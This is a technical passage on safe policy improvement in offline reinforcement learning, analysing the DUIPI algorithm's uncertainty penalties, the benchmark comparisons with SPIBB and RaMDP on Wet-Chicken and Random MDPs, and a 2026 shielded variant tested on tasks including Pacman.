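Hans and Udluft tested DUIPI on a two-dimensional version of Wet-Chicken, the canoeing benchmark. The canoeist's position is *x* along the river and *y* across it, and each step pays a reward of *x*. The waterfall is at *x* = *l*, the end of the river, and anyone who reaches it starts again at (0, 0). The canoeist can drift, hold position by paddling back one unit, paddle back two units, or move one unit to the left or right. On a river of width *w*, the next position along the river is

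$$x'=x+a+v+n,\qquad v=\frac{3y}{w},\qquad n\sim\text{uniform on }[-s,s],\quad s=3.5-v$$

rounded to a whole number, where *a* is 0, −1 or −2 depending on the paddling. The left side has no current but the strongest turbulence. On the right side the water is calm, but the current is too fast to paddle against. The best places are close to the waterfall, where a small misjudgement sends the canoeist back to the start.

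A few observations of a dangerous place on this river often include no falls. On the left edge of the 10 × 10 version, a canoeist at *x* = 8 who holds position lands somewhere between 3.5 and 10.5 before rounding, and goes over the waterfall with probability 1/7. Three recorded attempts include no fall 63% of the time. Random paddling from the top of the river seldom reaches such places, so ordinary value iteration often has only a few observations of them and can treat them as safe.

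Hans and Udluft generated data by random paddling, computed policies with γ = 0.95, and ran each policy for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. They repeated this 100 times for each amount of data. Policies that mixed actions did better than deterministic ones in every experiment. On the 10 × 10 river, they also computed 10,000 policies, each from 40,000 observations, to see how policy quality varied.

Setting ξ = 0.5 produced fewer poor policies and a higher average reward than using no caution. Setting ξ = 1 produced even fewer poor policies, but the average reward was lower. Hans and Udluft also tracked the 10% quantile, the reward that nine policies in ten exceed. This figure matters to a user who will deploy only one policy, since the average includes good policies that the user may never get. The best value of ξ can differ between the two measures.

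DUIPI performed poorly with few observations and a high ξ, when its policy stayed near the start of the river, where data was plentiful but rewards were low. Its overstated transition term probably made this worse. At γ = 0.95, a policy that earns 6 per step has a value of about 120. For an action with eight observations and two equally likely outcomes, worth 120 and 110, the correct standard deviation from the transition estimates is 1.9, but DUIPI gives 31. Even at ξ = 0.5, the penalty would exceed the difference between the two outcomes. The full-matrix method avoids this error.

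The 20 × 20 river was too large for the full-matrix method, so Hans and Udluft could compare DUIPI only with ordinary value iteration.

### Ten thousand runs against other safe methods, 2022

The largest comparison first appeared in a master's thesis by Scholl (2021), *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, and then in shorter form in Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*. It tested DUIPI against ordinary value iteration, the count-based penalties RaMDP and R-MIN, and several versions of SPIBB, which restrict how far the new policy may depart from the behaviour policy. The experiments left out robust MDPs because earlier studies had found them uncompetitive in practice.

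The Random MDPs task generates a new system for every run, with 50 states and four actions. Each action leads to one of four next states with random probabilities. The only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, so a good policy finds a short route. The behaviour policy's performance is about 90% of the way from that of random actions to that of the best policy. Because the behaviour policy is built using knowledge of the best policy, the researchers then turn one ordinary state into a second goal that played no part in building it.

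The other task is Wet-Chicken on a 5 × 5 river. The behaviour policy steers towards the middle and paddles back there, but takes a random action 10% of the time. Its value is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for purely random actions and 43.1 for the best policy.

Scholl and colleagues ran every method 10,000 times on each task and reported the mean and the 1%-CVaR, which is the average over the worst 100 runs. The methods rank very differently on the two measures.

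| Method | Random MDPs, mean | Random MDPs, 1%-CVaR | Wet-Chicken, mean | Wet-Chicken, 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUIPI | joint best from 20 trajectories | very poor below 100 trajectories, best above | among the worst | better than RaMDP |
| RaMDP | joint best from 20 trajectories | very poor with little data | best | weak |
| Best SPIBB version | next best | good from the start | close behind RaMDP | best |
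| Ordinary value iteration | fairly good | worst | among the worst | worst |

The best version in the SPIBB family, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, limits how much probability the policy may add to actions that are rare in the data, but not how much it may remove. It has no proven guarantee. It does well in the worst cases with little data because it then stays close to a behaviour policy that already works. DUIPI has no such fallback. With few trajectories, its standard deviations depend heavily on the prior, and in the worst 1% of data sets the data are also misleading.

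The standard errors in Scholl's thesis for Random MDPs are below 0.001 for the mean and at most 0.006 for the 1%-CVaR, on a scale where 0 is the behaviour policy and 1 the best policy. On the river they reach 0.7 for the 1%-CVaR of some methods, so small differences in that column mean little. The thesis differs slightly from the conference paper in that DUIPI and RaMDP take the lead on Random MDPs at 50 trajectories instead of 20. DUIPI also kept up with the SPIBB family in the worst runs on the river, a result reported only in the thesis.

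### Why DUIPI did well on one task and badly on the other

Scholl and colleagues attribute DUIPI's poor average performance on the river to the difficulty of estimating the variance in a more complex environment. They do not say which part of the estimate goes wrong, but the size of the values is a likely cause, because DUIPI's transition term grows as values move further from zero. Values lie between 0 and 1 on Random MDPs and are around 30 on the river.

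To compare the tuned penalties, suppose an action has *N* records and several outcomes of similar value, leaving aside whatever either method carries back from later states. RaMDP subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt N$, using the κ that did best in each task. The DUIPI figures assume a typical value of 0.5 on Random MDPs and 30 on the river.

| Penalty for one action | Random MDPs | Wet-Chicken |
|---|---|---|
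| RaMDP | $0.05/\sqrt N$ | $2/\sqrt N$ |
| DUIPI | $0.04/\sqrt N$ | $12/\sqrt N$ |

On Random MDPs, DUIPI and RaMDP have almost the same penalty and tied for the best mean performance. On the river, DUIPI's penalty is about six times RaMDP's, although outcomes of similar value should cause hardly any transition uncertainty. The behaviour policy takes each of its less favoured actions only 2% of the time, so a penalty this large keeps DUIPI on the policy's usual actions long after the data would justify better ones. This fits the comparison of bounds, where DUIPI, with a higher ξ, needed more than 50,000 steps to do anything but copy those usual actions.

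The canoeist also keeps returning to the same few places, and DUIPI understates the uncertainty in such loops. Its ranking of actions therefore contains two opposite errors, one that understates uncertainty and one that overstates it.

The tasks also differ in how likely a mistake is to reduce performance. Scholl drew a million random deterministic policies for the river and for one of the Random MDPs. Their values formed a roughly symmetric bell shape on the Random MDP, but on the river most were bad, and the rule behind the behaviour policy was better than the vast majority of them. A method that departs from the behaviour policy for the wrong reason is therefore more likely to end up with a worse policy on the river, which favours the SPIBB family.

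### What the tuned values of ξ mean

Among the settings searched, DUIPI performed best with ξ = 0.1 on Random MDPs and ξ = 0.5 on the river. If the errors are normal and the standard deviations correct, the true value exceeds DUIPI's lower value with a probability of only 54% at ξ = 0.1 and 69% at ξ = 0.5. The lower value is therefore a weak guarantee at the settings that performed best, whereas the separate test of the bounds used ξ = 2.33.

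A small ξ can still be useful because it breaks near-ties in favour of the better-known action. On Random MDPs, much of the protection came from a rule in this version of DUIPI that avoids actions missing from the dataset. According to Scholl's thesis, the original version needed ξ = 0.5 on the same task. With the rule removing the most dangerous choices, ξ = 0.1 was enough.

Scholl chose each setting by looking at how policies performed on the true system, especially how often they did worse than the behaviour policy. Someone with only a fixed data set cannot do this. The results therefore show what each method can achieve with a well-chosen setting, and a user who has to guess ξ should expect worse performance. The two tuned values differ by a factor of five, which suggests that a setting tuned for one task is a poor guide to the setting for another.

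### Adding a shield, 2026

Galesloot and colleagues combined DUIPI with a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the algorithm chooses among the rest. The user must specify the unsafe states, the target states, and which transitions are possible, while the transition probabilities are estimated from the data.

The construction begins with the intervals described in the section on robust methods, one for each possible transition. With a probability of at least 90%, all of them contain the true transition probabilities. The next step is to calculate how likely the controller is to reach a target before an unsafe state if the true probabilities are the worst ones the intervals allow and the controller acts as safely as it can from then on:

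$$W(s,a)=\min_{p\,\in\,\text{intervals}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\max_{a'}W(s',a')$$

Targets have value 1 and unsafe states have value 0. This is the robust Bellman update with a probability of safety in place of a reward. The shield then allows an action only if $W(s,a)>1-\theta$, where θ is the risk the user chooses to tolerate.

Suppose the model has 1,000 possible transitions, θ is 0.2, and an action leads either to a target or to an unsafe state. If 5 of 100 recorded uses ended in the unsafe state, the interval extends 0.22 above the recorded frequency of 0.05, so the worst-case risk is 27% and the shield blocks the action. If 20 of 400 uses ended there, the frequency is the same but the interval extends only 0.11 above it, so the worst-case risk is 16% and the shield allows the action.

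For shielded DUIPI, Galesloot and colleagues set the lower value of every blocked action to minus infinity, so a blocked action never ranks highest. They also start the iteration from the behaviour policy with the blocked actions removed. This starting point has little effect if the first step has size 1, as in the published update.

They tested DUIPI and SPIBB with and without the shield on four tasks, with 1,000 runs for each method and amount of data:

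| Task | States | What is unsafe | Tolerated risk θ | DUIPI's ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs with traps | 50 | five trap states | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wet-Chicken | 26 | going over the waterfall | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | holes in slippery ice | 0.2 | 1 |
| Pacman | 117,649 | meeting either of two ghosts | 0.01 | 1 |

Pacman is a 7 × 7 maze in which the state records the positions of the player and both ghosts. This gives 49³ states, about 90 times as many as the finest turbine grid. The full-matrix method would be infeasible at that size, but DUIPI remained practical.

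With little data, the shielded versions had higher averages than the unshielded ones, and the gain in the 1%-CVaR was generally larger. With plenty of data, both performed about equally well. The effect was strongest in Pacman, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every data size. On Frozen Lake, shielded policies learned from small data sets often failed to reach the goal, but they almost never had a negative value. The unshielded ones missed the goal and also took unsafe actions. On Random MDPs, even the shielded policies began slightly below zero, because many actions there can eventually lead to a trap.

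Part of the gain comes from the list of unsafe states, which unshielded DUIPI does not use. The tasks also favour the shield, because every unsafe state carries a negative reward and avoiding it improves the score. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that the shield can block high-reward actions that carry a small risk. They kept θ fixed for all data sizes, so the shield allows more actions as the intervals narrow. On some tasks, the shielded behaviour policy got worse with more data.

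### Which part guarantees what

Shielded DUIPI has one proven component and one approximate one:

| Component | Statement | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Each allowed action leaves a way to reach a target before danger with probability at least 1 − θ | Intervals that contain the true model (at least 90% probability), and an action that passes in every state |
| DUIPI's penalty | The true value exceeds the lower value with a nominal probability of 52% to 84% | Normal errors, a suitable prior and negligible covariances |

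Neither component guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. Shielded SPIBB has an improvement guarantee, but only relative to the shielded behaviour policy. The experiments also let it change actions after only a handful of observations, far too few for the guarantee to have a useful margin.

The safety statement is also weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that the controller takes the safest actions afterwards. For example, a state might have a completely safe route to the target and a second action that earns a reward, returns to the same state 90% of the time and otherwise ends in disaster. If the probabilities are well known, the second action is allowed at θ = 0.2, since the controller can still take the safe route afterwards with probability 0.9. A policy that uses it ten times in a row has a 65% chance of disaster, even though each action is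 allowed. Galesloot and colleagues say they ignore past risk to keep the calculation tractable.

The theorem assumes that a safe enough action always exists, so with little data it may not apply in many states. In the model with 1,000 transitions, an action that could lead straight to danger needs at least 124 recorded uses without failure to pass at θ = 0.2. At Pacman's θ = 0.01, it needs about 50,000. Where no action passes, the shield falls back on the one closest to the threshold and any others within a small margin of it. This is a sensible way to rank actions, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The gains were largest with small data sets, so they probably come more from this ranking, and from knowing which transitions are possible, than from the 90% guarantee.
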